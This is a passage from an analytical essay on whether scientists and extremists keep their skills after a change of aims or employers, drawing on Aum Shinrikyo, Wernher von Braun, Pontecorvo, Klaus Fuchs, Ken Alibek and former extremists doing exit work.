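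Aum's scientists may also have pursued science-fiction weapons because they were interested in them before they joined. According to The Strategist, the sect mixed Buddhist and Hindu teachings with Christian writings about the apocalypse and Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. That mixture must have appealed especially to scientifically trained people who already liked such ideas. A physicist who dreamed about plasma guns at 19 and pursued them at 30, when an organisation was willing to pay for the work, would not have lost any ability. Interviews or letters from before these members joined could help show which of them already had such interests.

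The later work of two members makes permanent damage to their abilities unlikely. While in detention, Hirose wrote mathematics reference books for schoolchildren. Nakagawa published an article in a Japanese chemistry magazine in 2016, in which he called Asahara a "criminal" (Japan Today's *Ex-Aum cult member on death row calls founder 'criminal' in memoir* (2016)). But school mathematics demands little of a trained physicist, and both men had by then turned against what they had done, so their abilities could have suffered while they believed and recovered afterwards.

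### Obedience or the aim itself?

If the scientists understood their results and ignored them, the most likely reason is Asahara's authority over them. His followers treated his orders as divine will, and the sect punished disobedience. Members of his inner circle ran many of the projects and exaggerated their progress to please him. When ordered to spread the material, the scientists would have found it difficult to reply that it hadn't harmed the mice.

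State programmes provide a rough comparison, because many of their scientists worked under frightening leaders but had not gone through a religious conversion. Eden cites the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's study of nuclear weapons programmes in Iraq and Libya. Scientists and officials there were so afraid of Saddam Hussein and Muammar al-Gaddafi that they gave unrealistic accounts of their progress, and both programmes failed. Fear of a ruler was apparently enough to cause many of the problems that Aum also had.

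One could fairly object that obedience was the aim in Aum. If a devotee wanted above all to serve his guru, a tyrant wasn't keeping him from his real purpose. In that case, the exaggerated reports would have served the scientists' new goal quite well, since they kept the guru happy. We wouldn't need to suppose that the scientists had become worse at planning or at reading data.

The sect's stated aim of hastening the apocalypse required weapons that worked, so members who sincerely shared it should have been more careful about failed tests. Their carelessness also suggests that staying in favour with Asahara mattered more to them than the result. It doesn't show whether they acted from devotion or fear, and in someone like Nakagawa, who went from depression to a cell full of sermons, the two may have been hard to separate.

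A clean test of whether faith or obedience caused the failures would need a scientist who shared the faith but didn't have to please Asahara, or one who had to please him without sharing the faith. The man who killed under threat comes close to the second, but he wasn't doing research. For the first, a historian would want private notebooks in which a believer assessed his own results. If the notes were sound and the reports to Asahara were not, obedience would explain the difference. If the same delusions appeared in both, this case would support the co-shaped model much better than it does now.

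### What the prison interviews can establish

Danzig's team held 25 interviews between 2008 and 2012, mostly with Tsuchiya and Nakagawa, who were on death row. Each prison visit lasted an hour or less, and the team couldn't record them. Such interviews are fairly good evidence about training, rank and who gave orders to whom, much of which other people could confirm. They are poorer evidence about what someone understood on a particular day in 1990, and both men had gaps in their memories.

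They also had a reason to emphasise obedience. *The Risk of Religious Freedom* (Sakurai, 2006) reports that members who had killed were sentenced to death or life imprisonment, and neither man's death sentence was final when the interviews began. A defendant in that position is better off saying that he followed orders than that he came up with ideas. Danzig and colleagues were aware of this and still thought that most members had simply done as they were told. They may well be right, but the evidence for this explanation comes largely from people who stood to gain from it.

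Most of the people who could have contradicted them never spoke. Asahara never explained the attack, and Mori believes he had suffered a mental collapse by the time of his trial. Murai, who passed on the order to release the sarin, was stabbed to death about a month after the attack. Another senior member, Yoshihiro Inoue, testified that he and Asahara had planned the attack to ward off a police investigation, but later withdrew his testimony. Endo would not talk to Danzig's team, so most of what they learned about the failed biological programme came from his colleagues. Japan executed Endo in July 2018, along with Asahara, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa.

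## When scientists changed sides, did their aims change or only their employer?

Aum's scientists took on a new faith, unfamiliar work and a bad employer within a few years. Many of the scientists who changed countries around the Second World War kept doing much the same work, so it should be easier to see what happened to their skill. But a new country doesn't imply a new aim. A rocket engineer who worked for Germany in 1944 and the United States in 1946 may have come to want something new for its own sake. He may also have wanted the same thing as before and found someone else to pay for it, or he may have had no choice because soldiers put him on a train.

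Each of these possibilities should lead to different behavior. An engineer with a new terminal aim should be willing to give up things he used to value, including rockets, if the aim requires it. An engineer with a new patron should start looking for another patron when the money for rockets runs out. A captive should leave when the guards let him. Only the engineer with a new terminal aim belongs in the bottom row of the aim-by-task table, but the other two are useful comparisons.

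### Chemists who changed only their country

In April 1933 the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish civil servants, including university staff. Of the 535 chemistry professors and junior lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 had lost their posts by 1941, and 26 of those ended up working in the United States. They had left because of persecution, and there is no reason to think their aims in chemistry had changed.

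The economists Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014), in *German Jewish émigrés and US invention*, estimated that the arrival of the émigré chemists raised patenting by American inventors in the chemists' fields by 31%. According to a 2013 working version of the paper, the calculation covered the 166 technology classes in which German academic chemists held American patents. The émigrés had patents in 60 of them.

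| | American patents per class per year before 1933 | After 1933 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 classes with émigré patents | 149.3 | 287.3 |
| 106 classes with patents only by other German chemists | 218.4 | 248.6 |

Patenting rose by 138.0 in the émigrés' classes and by 30.2 in the comparison classes, a difference of 107.8. After the economists adjusted for foreign patenting, the age of each technology, and agreements between firms to share patents, the difference fell to 75.4. That is 31% of the comparison classes' average of 240.9 over the whole period.

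The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, based on the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could hardly have chosen a speciality for its prospects in America. This gave 170.1 extra patents per class per year, or 71% more. The second estimate is more relevant here because it reflects knowledge the chemists brought with them from Germany. Neither estimate is entirely secure, because allowing each field to follow its own earlier trend made the first much less precise and lowered the figures behind the second.

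Neither percentage measures how much skill the émigrés kept. The economists excluded the émigrés' own patents, so they measured the response of other people, most of them Americans who had never patented in any of these fields. A chemist who had lost a fifth of his skill might still have attracted many followers. But few people would have followed chemists who could no longer do good work, so a large part of the émigrés' skill must have survived the move.

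The émigrés' own patents are a better guide to how long the move slowed their work. As a group they received fewer than five American patents a year until 1940, then about ten a year until the early 1950s, when many were nearing retirement. Patents took an average of 3.3 years to issue, so the émigrés had probably begun applying more often in about 1937. Some struggled to find work. The chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, often called the father of modern biochemistry, reportedly because he "looked" too Jewish. A few unproductive years are therefore normal for scientists who change countries, even when their subject and aims stay the same.

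### Von Braun's new patron

Operation Paperclip was the American programme that recruited German scientists and engineers after the war. Its most famous recruit was Wernher von Braun, whose team had developed the V-2 missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. He had worked for the German army's ordnance department since 1932, when he was 20, and became technical director of its rocket centre at Peenemünde in 1937, according to the White Sands Missile Range Museum's *White Sands Missile Range Hall of Fame Biographies*.

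As Germany collapsed, von Braun and dozens of his colleagues compared the countries that might sponsor their work next. They surrendered to American forces on 2 May 1945 because they thought the United States could support that work better than Britain or the Soviet Union could (Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Wernher von Braun*).

The work hardly changed at first. According to NASA Earth Observatory, von Braun arrived in September 1945 under contract to the US Army, which brought over about 120 of his associates, and he directed V-2 launches in New Mexico for five years. The army had also shipped trainloads of rocket parts. The men were firing the same rocket for a different army, which puts them in the table's top left-hand cell with the accountant who carries on as before.

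It took them much longer to achieve anything new. A lack of money for advanced missiles frustrated the Germans, and the American government took no serious interest until the Korean War (The German Way's *V2 Rocket Development • Peenemünde • Fort Bliss*). In 1950 the group moved to Huntsville, Alabama, where it developed the Redstone missile and its successors. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 and the US Navy's Vanguard rocket blew up, von Braun's team put the first American satellite into orbit in January 1958, more than twelve years after he arrived. His greatest achievement was the Saturn V, which carried astronauts to the Moon in 1969.

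Given this record, changing employers is very unlikely to have damaged the team's abilities much. But the record can't show how much of their skill the Germans brought with them, because they had two decades to learn more and thousands of Americans were working on the same rockets by the 1960s.

Von Braun said that he had wanted the same thing all along. His biographer, the historian Michael Neufeld, wrote that he "stuck to the line" that he was a scientist without politics who wanted only to travel into space (quoted in Denison Forum's *Today in history*). Neufeld's wording suggests that he didn't entirely believe this. The claim was convenient for von Braun, who had built weapons in a factory that used enslaved labourers, because it made the weapons and the labourers incidental to a noble purpose.

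But von Braun's behaviour in 1945 fits the claim fairly well. It would also fit a man who wanted to build the largest possible rockets, or to be in charge of whoever was building them. He could have kept any of these aims after changing sides, so his move tests whether an engineer's skill survives a new employer but not a new aim.

### Why the documents weren't enough

The Allies also tried to take German knowledge without taking the Germans. The historian Douglas O'Reagan compares these efforts in his dissertation, *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (2014), and in a later book, *Taking Nazi Technology*. According to his summary of the book, the American programme screened about 3 billion pages from German factories and research institutes and turned tens of millions of them into reports for sale. The Allies repeatedly found that written material was not enough and that they had to work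 closely with Germans over a long period. O'Reagan quotes the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said in 1948 that "the best way to send information is to wrap it up in a person."

Tacit knowledge was missing, and Aum's virologist had also lacked it when he tried to work with bacteria. O'Reagan cites the historian David Kaiser, who found that physicists could rarely learn to use Feynman diagrams, a pictorial method of calculating what particles do, from articles alone. They needed to learn in person from someone who had also been taught in person. France came closer to this kind of teaching in its occupation zone by sending students to train in German institutes and bringing German experts to visit French industries, according to *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*, Cassidy's (2019) review of O'Reagan's book.

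Moving people didn't guarantee success. According to Cassidy, O'Reagan concludes that the whole enterprise only partly succeeded. Americans left many reels of microfilm unread because nobody had indexed them. The Soviets shipped entire buildings home and then lacked the blueprints to rebuild them. Many of the displaced scientists had little to do because their new hosts didn't need what they knew.

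Colleagues are part of *R*, the resources in the rough formula for performance. An engineer may know how to design a fuel pump but rely on a particular metalworker who understands what he means by a good weld. Von Braun moved with about 120 people who already knew how to work together. A scientist who defects alone leaves his colleagues behind, so his work could deteriorate even if he forgot nothing and his aims stayed the same.

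### The colleagues who went east

Helmut Gröttrup was one of von Braun's closest associates at Peenemünde. After the war he worked for the Soviet occupiers in Germany, leading several hundred Germans who were redrawing the plans of the V-2 and getting it back into production (Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*). In May 1946 Stalin signed a secret decision to move the work and the experts to the Soviet Union. On 22 October, without consulting them, Soviet forces rounded up the experts and their families and sent them east in sealed trains (War on the Rocks).

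The Space Review reports that the Soviets took more than 270 rocket specialists, some of whom went willingly, while RussianSpaceWeb cites newer Russian research that found 177, including 24 with doctorates. Both figures are higher than the number who went to America, though that group included most of the leaders.

The German specialists on Gorodomlya, an island in a lake north-west of Moscow, worked for a branch of NII-88, the main Soviet institute for missile development, but the institute kept them away from its central projects. The aerodynamicist Werner Albring, who wrote a memoir of his time there, was one of those who spent years on the island without knowing whether they would ever go home (Skoobe's *Gorodomlya Island*). From 1951 the group could no longer work on important missile technology at all, and most of them went home in 1952.

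The Germans taken to the Soviet Union had far less to show for these years than von Braun's team eventually did. Even with German help, Soviet engineers took much longer than planners had hoped to assemble a working copy of the V-2. The dates suggest that the Germans achieved less because they were isolated, not because captives do poor work. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the order that set up the isolated branch is from 31 August 1946, almost two months before the trains left Germany, so the Soviet authorities had decided to isolate the Germans before seeing what they could do in the Soviet Union. The authorities apparently wanted to learn from the Germans and then manage without them.

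The two groups also differed less in the early years than their later reputations suggest. By 1950 the Americans had mostly used von Braun's team to fire old V-2s. The large gap opened later, when the US Army paid its Germans to design new rockets and the Soviet government took its Germans off serious work. Both groups came from the same rocket programme, and many members had the same training, so most of the gap is probably due to *R*.

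Lower effort may also have contributed. An abducted man has good reason to do no more than he must, but he may work as hard as ever if he loves rockets or wants better rations for his children. Nobody measured how hard the Germans worked. The evidence is also complicated by politics, because for decades it suited the Soviet authorities to treat the German contribution as insignificant. So the case shows only that a government can get very little out of skilled people if it keeps them away from the work, not that coercion damages skill.

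### Defectors who already believed

The Italian physicist Bruno Pontecorvo moved to the Soviet Union voluntarily. He had joined Enrico Fermi's research group in Rome as a student and later helped design a nuclear reactor in Canada. He was working at Harwell, the British atomic research centre, when he disappeared with his family in the summer of 1950. The public did not learn where he was until about five years later. He spent the rest of his career at Dubna, a research town north of Moscow.

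Pontecorvo had his best-known idea after the move. In 1957 he proposed that neutrinos, very light particles that pass through almost everything, could change from one type into another as they travelled. Most physicists then thought that neutrinos had no mass, which would have made such changes, now called neutrino oscillations, impossible. In 1967 he worked out that if oscillations did happen, detectors on Earth might catch only half of the neutrinos expected from the Sun. Soon afterwards an American experiment caught fewer than expected, and physicists eventually confirmed that oscillations were the reason.

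Pontecorvo's colleague Bilenky (2006), in *Bruno Pontecorvo*, described his career as a single chain of connected ideas about neutrinos, several of which came before 1950. In 1946, in Canada, Pontecorvo worked out how to detect neutrinos. An experimenter would leave a large tank of a chlorine compound near a neutrino source for about a month, while a few chlorine atoms turned into radioactive argon, and would then extract the argon and count its decays. The American experiment that found too few solar neutrinos used this method. Pontecorvo's work in Canada thus provided a way to test an idea he later had in the Soviet Union.

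Pontecorvo's first Dubna logbook, which begins on 1 November 1950, confirms the continuity. According to *Concluding Remarks* (Maiani, 2014), a summary of a conference on him, he was planning particle experiments within weeks of arriving, in small, precise handwriting with few corrections. In one formula he marked the two neutrinos from a decaying particle differently, perhaps because he was still wondering, as he had in Canada, whether they were of different types. The logbook covers the first months after the move, a period for which most cases have no record.

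The logbook contains no nuclear-energy work, and Maiani thinks it shows no sign of a former atomic spy. That is weaker evidence, since a physicist doing secret work would probably have recorded it elsewhere. Historians still debate whether Pontecorvo was a spy (Physics Today's *Q&amp;A*). In 1951 Fermi predicted that Pontecorvo would help the Soviets more through his "general scientific competence" than through anything he had learned on the Canadian and British projects.

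Pontecorvo lost access to suitable equipment when he moved. Dubna's accelerator was among the most powerful in the world but unsuitable for testing his ideas, according to *Il fisico del neutrino* (2013). In 1959 he proposed an experiment to find out whether there were two types of neutrino, but Dubna never built the proton beam he had in mind. An American team answered the question in 1962 with a better method and later won a Nobel Prize for the work. Close (2013) believes, in *Bruno Pontecorvo*, that Pontecorvo's Soviet career might have brought him two Nobel Prizes that went to others.

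Pontecorvo's terminal aims probably did not change. *Bruno Pontecorvo and neutrino physics* (2009) quotes a colleague who called him a "communist-idealist" when he arrived, so the move did not make him a communist. He had loved physics for even longer. Close thinks that news of an FBI investigation finally persuaded him to leave, which would make fear the immediate cause. He could pursue both physics and communism after the move because the Soviet state gave him a laboratory. He kept both aims and lost little skill, as either model would predict.

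Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, American electrical engineers, were also communists long before they defected. They belonged to a Communist Party cell with Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, whom the United States executed in 1953 for passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. They spied for the Soviets during the Second World War while working on American military electronics, mainly radar, and fled when the authorities closed in on the Rosenbergs. After several years in Prague, they moved to the Soviet Union in 1956 under the names Josef Berg and Filipp Staros.

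Staros and Berg did better in the Soviet Union than their reputation in the United States suggested. People who had known them in America remembered them as "competent, but not particularly outstanding" (Physics Today, 1985). In the 1960s Staros ran a design bureau in Leningrad that was the Soviet centre for microelectronics and small computers. Steven Usdin, who knew Berg and wrote a book about the two men, counts them among the founders of the Soviet microelectronics and computer industries (Wilson Center's *Engineering Communism*). *Integral Memory Cubes* (Lashevsky, Havkin and Lavrentyev, 2014), by three writers who had known the pair, describes a compact magnetic memory that Staros and Berg's team built. It withstood radiation so well that a factory was still making it for spare parts in 2010.

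One explanation for their rise is that they worked harder once their job served a cause they believed in. A simpler one is that ordinary American training was rare and valuable in the Soviet Union of 1956, and that the government gave them a laboratory and later a bureau to run. They could have risen that far without becoming any better at electronics, so their careers show the risk of judging skill by success.

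In 1962 they proposed their largest project, making the new town of Zelenograd a national centre for microelectronics. It became one, but Asia Times judges that it soon failed in its mission. The failure may have had more to do with the Soviet economy than with the engineers, who before long were working mainly in Leningrad again.

They did keep their American ideas of good engineering. *Can-do spirit versus the apparatchiks*, Gerovitch's review of Usdin's book, describes them as men who admired American engineering, opposed the American political system, fought Soviet bureaucracy and still believed in communism. A person can evidently keep a skill and its standards without being loyal to the country where he learned them.

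### One job, two masters

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, served two sides at once, passing results to Soviet agents throughout his work on the atomic bomb. He went to New York in late 1943 with a British delegation to work on the bomb and moved to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, in August 1944. There he estimated the bomb's energy yield and worked on implosion, the method used in the plutonium bomb (Nuclear Museum). Hans Bethe, who ran his division, considered him one of its most valuable members.

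No colleague suspected Fuchs, not even the young theorist who shared his office for two years. When he couldn't bring a document to a meeting, he wrote down the equations and data from memory beforehand. Back in England he became head of theory at Harwell, and he told the Soviets, before the Cabinet knew, that Britain was building a bomb (London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*).

He resembles the preacher who kept leading services after he stopped believing, but his work is easier to judge because other physicists at Los Alamos could check his calculations. His success counts against the idea that experts must share their employer's purpose to do first-rate work.

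But the co-shaped model doesn't require that, and Fuchs's own values seem to have stayed the same while he worked. His secret aim also gave him a good reason to do the official job well, because a sound calculation was as useful to the Soviets as to the Americans, and a careless one could have lost him his access. A harder case would be a spy ordered to ruin the project, who would have to keep thinking up good ideas and then suppress them.

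Fuchs later said in his own defence that he had lived in "controlled schizophrenia", which resembles Lifton's idea of doubling. The judge was not persuaded. Fuchs also told MI5, the British security service, that his conscience had compelled him to confess (MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*). If his loyalties really had changed by January 1950, nobody could compare his work before and after the change, because he was soon in prison.

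### Two cases in which the aim may have changed

The table sorts these scientists by what changed. The entries for aims are judgements, since no one can read them off a career.

| Scientist | Terminal aim | Task | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Émigré chemists | Old | Old | Country and language |
| Von Braun in 1945 | Old | Old | Patron |
| Gröttrup's group | Old | Old at first | Freedom and access to the main work |
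| Pontecorvo | Old | Old | Equipment |
| Barr and Sarant | Old | Related | Authority and resources |
| Fuchs | Old | Old | Nothing visible |
| Von Braun after his conversion | Possibly new | Old | Little at first |
| Alibek | Possibly new | New | Country, rank and cause |

The scientists in all but the last two rows show that experts can work for new employers, which few people would have doubted. Their careers rule out the extreme view that expertise depends so heavily on a particular institution or country that it can't survive elsewhere. But the swappable-goal and co-shaped models both allow expertise to survive such a move.

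Von Braun's religious conversion is more interesting than his surrender because, on paper, his beliefs changed while he kept his job, his colleagues and his work on rockets. While he was living at Fort Bliss in Texas, a neighbour invited him to church. He expected something like a country club and found a small white building with a lively congregation. AG News' *This Week in AG History*, a denominational account, says that he had been a Lutheran in name but an atheist in practice, and that he realised he had been morally adrift and surrendered himself to God.

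In a sceptical opinion piece, *The strange resurrection of Wernher von Braun*, Schroeder (2022) says that von Braun joined the church mostly to please churchgoing superiors. If so, religion was a means to his old aims. Yet he was still speaking about God and science in 1971, long after he became famous, and in 1976 he was working on a paper for a Lutheran synod while in hospital with cancer (Wheaton College). He had no superiors to please by then, so this is reasonable evidence that he was sincere at the end of his life, though he may have joined for his career and come to believe later.

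Even a sincere conversion may not have changed what he wanted from rockets. In the 1971 talk he said he was certain that Christ would encourage scientific research, as a way to understand and admire God's handiwork. That gave him a religious reason to do what he had wanted to do since boyhood. A conflict between his faith and that ambition, such as a conviction that God wanted him to leave the missile business, would have shown more clearly whether his aims had changed, but he apparently never faced one.

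His work is also a poor measure of any change in his own skill. In the late 1940s his team was mainly launching rockets it had designed before his conversion, so a modest loss of inventiveness would hardly have shown, and his colleagues could have made up for it. His later success makes a large and permanent loss implausible, but the case can't rule out a smaller or temporary one.

The evidence for a change of aim is stronger for Ken Alibek, though his tasks changed too. He spent nearly twenty years in the Soviet biological weapons programme, the last four as first deputy director of its civilian arm, Biopreparat, responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities (Alibek (1999), in *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek*). He defected to the United States in 1992, spent a year answering the CIA's questions, and later became a professor at George Mason University (The Independent). There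 he worked on defence against biological weapons, and he saw countering their threat as his mission, according to Alexandrov, in *Preventing the Threat of Biological Weapons*.

He could have come to value protecting people for its own sake. Or he could have wanted to protect his country all along and changed his mind about which weapons and governments endangered it, which would put him in the top row with the banker. His own account isn't enough to show which happened, because his new career rewarded him for describing his change as complete.

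The Los Angeles Times (2007) reported that, fifteen years after he defected, American officials still valued what he had told them about the Soviet programme. His new research was less successful. According to the newspaper, his most sensational findings, made with American colleagues, had not withstood review by other scientists, and he had resigned as head of the university's biodefence centre during internal disputes.

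Alibek's new job may explain this pattern, which at first sight fits the co-shaped model's prediction that factual knowledge survives and judgement weakens. He had gone from running a vast organisation to leading research at a university, where outsiders could examine his results. His Soviet work was secret, so no outside scientist had been able to examine it. His American research may have been no worse than his earlier work, and a person who is good at managing 40 facilities is not necessarily as good at laboratory research.

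## Can former extremists turn their old skills against extremism?

Ken Alibek went from making biological weapons to working on defences against them. Some formers, people who have left an extremist movement and rejected it, make a similar reversal by doing exit work, which means helping others leave a violent movement. If the swappable-goal model is right, a good recruiter who becomes a former should also be good at talking people out of the movement, since he can use the same persuasive skills for the opposite purpose.

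Several organisations rely on former extremists. Ingo Hasselbach, once a neo-Nazi leader in East Berlin, founded EXIT-Deutschland in 2000 with Bernd Wagner, a former police detective, to help people leave the German far right. *The Ethics of Using Formers to Prevent and Counter Violent Extremism* (Papatheodorou, 2023) names four American non-profits whose services involve former extremists: Life After Hate, Parents for Peace, Parallel Networks and Beyond Barriers. Former extremists also speak in schools, brief the police and appear in videos that challenge extremist propaganda.

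### Knowledge, persuasion and credibility

*The Role of Formers in Countering Violent Extremism* (Tapley and Clubb, 2019) lists the abilities that supporters of this work credit to formers, drawing on research on both Western extremists and ex-combatants. Formers know how a movement works from the inside and where its conduct contradicts its claims, and they speak the same language as its members. Ex-combatants may also have learned leadership, teamwork, discipline and organisation. People may believe a former because he has lived through what he describes.

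Inside knowledge is mostly *K* in the rough formula for performance. It should survive a change of aim under either model, although it goes out of date. A man who left five years ago can explain how his group chose its leaders but probably not what it is planning this week. A recruiter's sense of when a lonely teenager is ready to hear about the cause is closer to *H*, the goal-specific heuristics that he would lose if the co-shaped model is right.

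Credibility isn't a skill, because it consists of what other people believe about the speaker. It belongs in *R* with money and equipment. A newspaper article can destroy a speaker's credibility overnight without reducing his skill at persuasion, even if people stop listening to him.

Recruitment and exit work may also be less alike than they look. A recruiter offers someone friends, a purpose and someone to blame, while an exit worker asks the same person to give those up, perhaps in return for counselling and help with job applications. A very good recruiter could fail at exit work without having lost any ability, because it is harder.

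### Jesse Morton's two careers

Jesse Morton did similar work for opposite causes. Born in Pennsylvania in 1978, he converted to Islam in 2000 and in 2007 co-founded Revolution Muslim, which recruited for al-Qaeda online and on the streets of New York, according to the American broadcaster VOA. Tobia (2016) reported in *How a former extremist became a counterterrorism analyst* that its website carried bomb-making instructions, training videos and chat rooms, and that the FBI said it had inspired a number of terrorist plots. Morton later told an audience at the Henry Jackson Society, in *Leaving Islamism*, that he had largely set the template for online recruitment in the West. This is his own claim, but the FBI's view suggests he was good at the job.

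The authorities arrested him in 2011, after he threatened the creators of the television comedy *South Park*. He became an FBI informant in exchange for leniency and served three years of an 11½-year sentence. In August 2016 George Washington University hired him to research counter-terrorism, according to *George Washington university hires former chief al-Qaeda recruiter to research counter-terrorism* (Revesz, 2016).

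Morton's success did not last. He had been an addict with bipolar disorder, and had gone to jail several times on drug charges before he took up al-Qaeda's cause. The New Republic reported that within months of his sudden fame, it was plain that no one could change from jihadist to patriot so quickly and completely. Devex's *A former jihadi on what ‘countering violent extremism’ gets wrong* reports that a setback revived doubts about his credibility, but that he kept working.

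In 2017 Jesse Morton launched Parallel Networks with Mitch Silber, a former New York police official who had once monitored him (Counter Extremism Project, *Jesse Morton*). He also worked on a counter-jihadist magazine. Morton told Devex that reaching extremist networks meant building a network opposed to hate, so he was again publishing, recruiting and organising. He died in December 2021, and an alliance of peace organisations later gave him an award.

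The setback damaged Morton's reputation more clearly than his abilities, because he could still found an organisation and put out a magazine afterwards. This is some evidence for the swappable-goal model. But his jobs and awards show that other professionals valued him, not how many extremists he persuaded to leave. His general education may also explain part of his success, since it would help someone run almost any charity. He had a degree in human services and a master's in international relations from Columbia University, where his studies included nonprofit management, according to Just Security's *Jesse Morton*.

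Morton's row in the aim-by-task table is also uncertain. Speckhard and Ellenberg (2020) describe how his first recruiter appealed to his need to get clean and to belong, then taught him to use violence in pursuit of social justice. Morton had come to hate everything he knew about himself, and he took a new name. This sounds like a new terminal aim. But if he wanted justice all along, he may only have changed his mind twice about how to get it. He also had an incentive for the second change, because helping the FBI shortened his sentence. He stayed in the work for years after his release, which suggests he was sincere, although by then it was also his living.

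Two other American careers show that success in this work depends on much besides skill. Christian Picciolini, a former white supremacist, closed his Free Radicals Project in 2021 and called for a change of focus in the field. Jeff Schoep, who had led the neo-Nazi National Socialist Movement, went to work for Beyond Barriers. In a 2020 headline, The New York Times asked readers whether they believed his Nazi days were over. Anyone who did not believe it would have had little reason to listen to him, however well he spoke.

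### Does the word "former" make a message more credible?

If a former extremist's past makes him credible, people should trust a message more when they learn he wrote it. Koehler, Clubb and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t Kill the Messenger*, tested this on a representative sample of British adults. They recruited 2,618 people through the polling company YouGov and kept the 2,082 who passed attention checks. Each person read a short warning about far-right recruitment, randomly attributed to a former right-wing extremist, a victim of far-right violence, a social worker, a police officer or nobody in particular.

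Readers then rated the message from 1 to 5 on trustworthiness, accuracy, fairness, completeness and lack of bias. The researchers combined the five ratings into one score. The average rating was close to the middle of the original scale, and they set it to zero. The police officer's version scored 0.11 above average and the unattributed version 0.11 below. The former extremist's version scored 0.08 below, which was not statistically distinguishable from the average. The messenger accounted for only 1% of the variation in people's ratings.

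The researchers also measured ethnocentrism, their stand-in for sympathy with the far right, by asking people, for example, whether immigrants enrich British culture. Their final model has this form:

credibility = *a* + *b* × *E*

*E* is a reader's ethnocentrism minus the average, *a* is the score that a reader of average ethnocentrism gives, and *b* is the change in that score per one-point rise in ethnocentrism. The standard deviation of *E* was 0.91. The last two columns show scores calculated from the published coefficients for readers one standard deviation below and above the average.

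| Messenger | *a* | *b* | Less ethnocentric reader | More ethnocentric reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None named | −0.10 | −0.32 | 0.19 | −0.39 |
| Former | −0.08 | −0.15 | 0.06 | −0.22 |
| Victim | −0.01 | −0.19 | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Social worker | 0.06 | −0.22 | 0.26 | −0.14 |
| Police officer | 0.12 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.01 |

Koehler and colleagues concluded that former extremists lack credibility with the far-right audience that exit programmes most need to reach. The more ethnocentric readers did rate the former extremist below average, but they rated the unattributed message even lower. The label therefore doesn't seem to have hurt the messenger's credibility with them, and may have helped a little. Apparently they objected more to the warning than to the person giving it. The least ethnocentric readers found every named messenger somewhat credible except the former extremist.

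The result may be weak partly because people give more weight to speakers who have something to lose. Former extremists may risk their safety by speaking out, but readers may not know this and may suspect them of wanting money or publicity. Readers also tend to trust formal expertise, which police officers have and former extremists may not.

The study is a poor guide to how committed extremists would react. Its far-right readers were just the more ethnocentric members of a sample that, on average, mildly disagreed with ethnocentric statements. The text warned people against joining the far right and did not try to persuade members to leave. Islamist sympathisers might also react very differently to a police officer.

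The experiment can't show whether recruiters' skills carry over, because all the messengers delivered the same warning. The ratings could reflect differences in reputation but not in skill. A real former recruiter chooses his own words, watches the listener's face and changes his approach when it isn't working. The results therefore weaken a common argument for hiring former extremists, but they provide no evidence that former extremists have become less persuasive.

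### Formers in front of real audiences

Two studies in schools found signs that pupils saw former extremists as authentic and credible, according to Koehler and colleagues. Maria Walsh and Antje Gansewig used a randomised trial with 564 pupils from 50 classes to evaluate workshops that a former right-wing extremist held in German schools. David Parker and Lasse Lindekilde ran a similar study with 1,931 young people in Denmark, who watched five former extremists speak for about ten minutes each.

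Neither study can show that being a former extremist made the difference, because the comparison groups had no event. A good teacher, or an actor with a dramatic story, might have impressed the pupils just as much. In Denmark a theatre company had scripted the speeches, so their quality was partly the work of professional writers. Most pupils are also a long way from joining a violent movement, so a speaker who holds their attention for an hour may still be unable to reach a boy who has already joined a neo-Nazi chat group.

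An online project by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research and policy organisation, came closer to exit work. Former extremists, survivors of extremism and counsellors tried to start private conversations with people who seemed at risk. Tapley and Clubb report that the former extremists were the most likely to get a first reply but completed the fewest conversations, because they had other commitments.

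Formers did worst of the three groups on completed conversations, but the stated reason suggests that the cause was a lack of time, and perhaps of effort, rather than of persuasive skill. Their success with first replies may reflect skill, since a former should know what kind of message an angry young man will answer, but it may equally reflect recipients' curiosity about someone with a violent past. The project could have separated these explanations by having counsellors send opening messages that formers had written.

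The project's evaluators thought formers could become effective with training and with financial and emotional support. CREST's *Countering violent extremism interventions*, a research summary from a British centre for security studies, likewise found that formers typically need training in teaching and in handling the emotional side of the work. A recruiter may never have had to support someone through months of doubt, or to avoid being drawn back into his own past while doing so.

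This need for training suggests that exit work is at least partly a new task, so most formers who do it belong in the right-hand column of the aim-by-task table. An early failure could come from inexperience. Morton had produced propaganda before, so his magazine was a better test of whether skills carry over than a first attempt at counselling would have been.

Professionals who have worked with formers are cautious about involving them. *On the Role of Formers in Violent Extremism Tertiary Prevention Programs* (McBride, Stern and Spurrell, 2025) reports on a one-day workshop in June 2023 with twelve American experts in preventing violent extremism, all of whom had worked with formers. The experts supported involving formers only with heavy reservations about their qualifications, their training and the kinds of work they should do, and did not treat a violent past as a qualification in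 itself. McBride and colleagues also found minimal support in earlier research for involving formers. The opinions of twelve people can't establish how well formers perform.

### Why the most changed formers may reach the fewest extremists

Tapley and Clubb distinguish former extremists who have given up both violence and the ideology behind it from those who have given up only violence. The first group can speak frankly against the movement. They are useful for reaching the general public and members already thinking of leaving, but committed members may see them as traitors.

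The second group can sometimes reach people the first cannot. In Northern Ireland, some ex-prisoners kept their political beliefs and their ties to the republican movement after they stopped fighting. Parts of their community respected them, and the police had little legitimacy in some of the areas where Catholic and Protestant neighbourhoods meet. The ex-prisoners could therefore step in there to stop fights from escalating, for instance around the annual marches.

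Their influence depended on their old comrades' trust, so they could not criticise the movement too strongly. Their work also sometimes sidelined victims or made past violence seem honourable. Tapley and Clubb think the conditions that gave them this influence are rare. In Burundi, for example, people tend to see former combatants as men who go back and forth between war and peace for personal gain, so a fighter's past earns him little respect.

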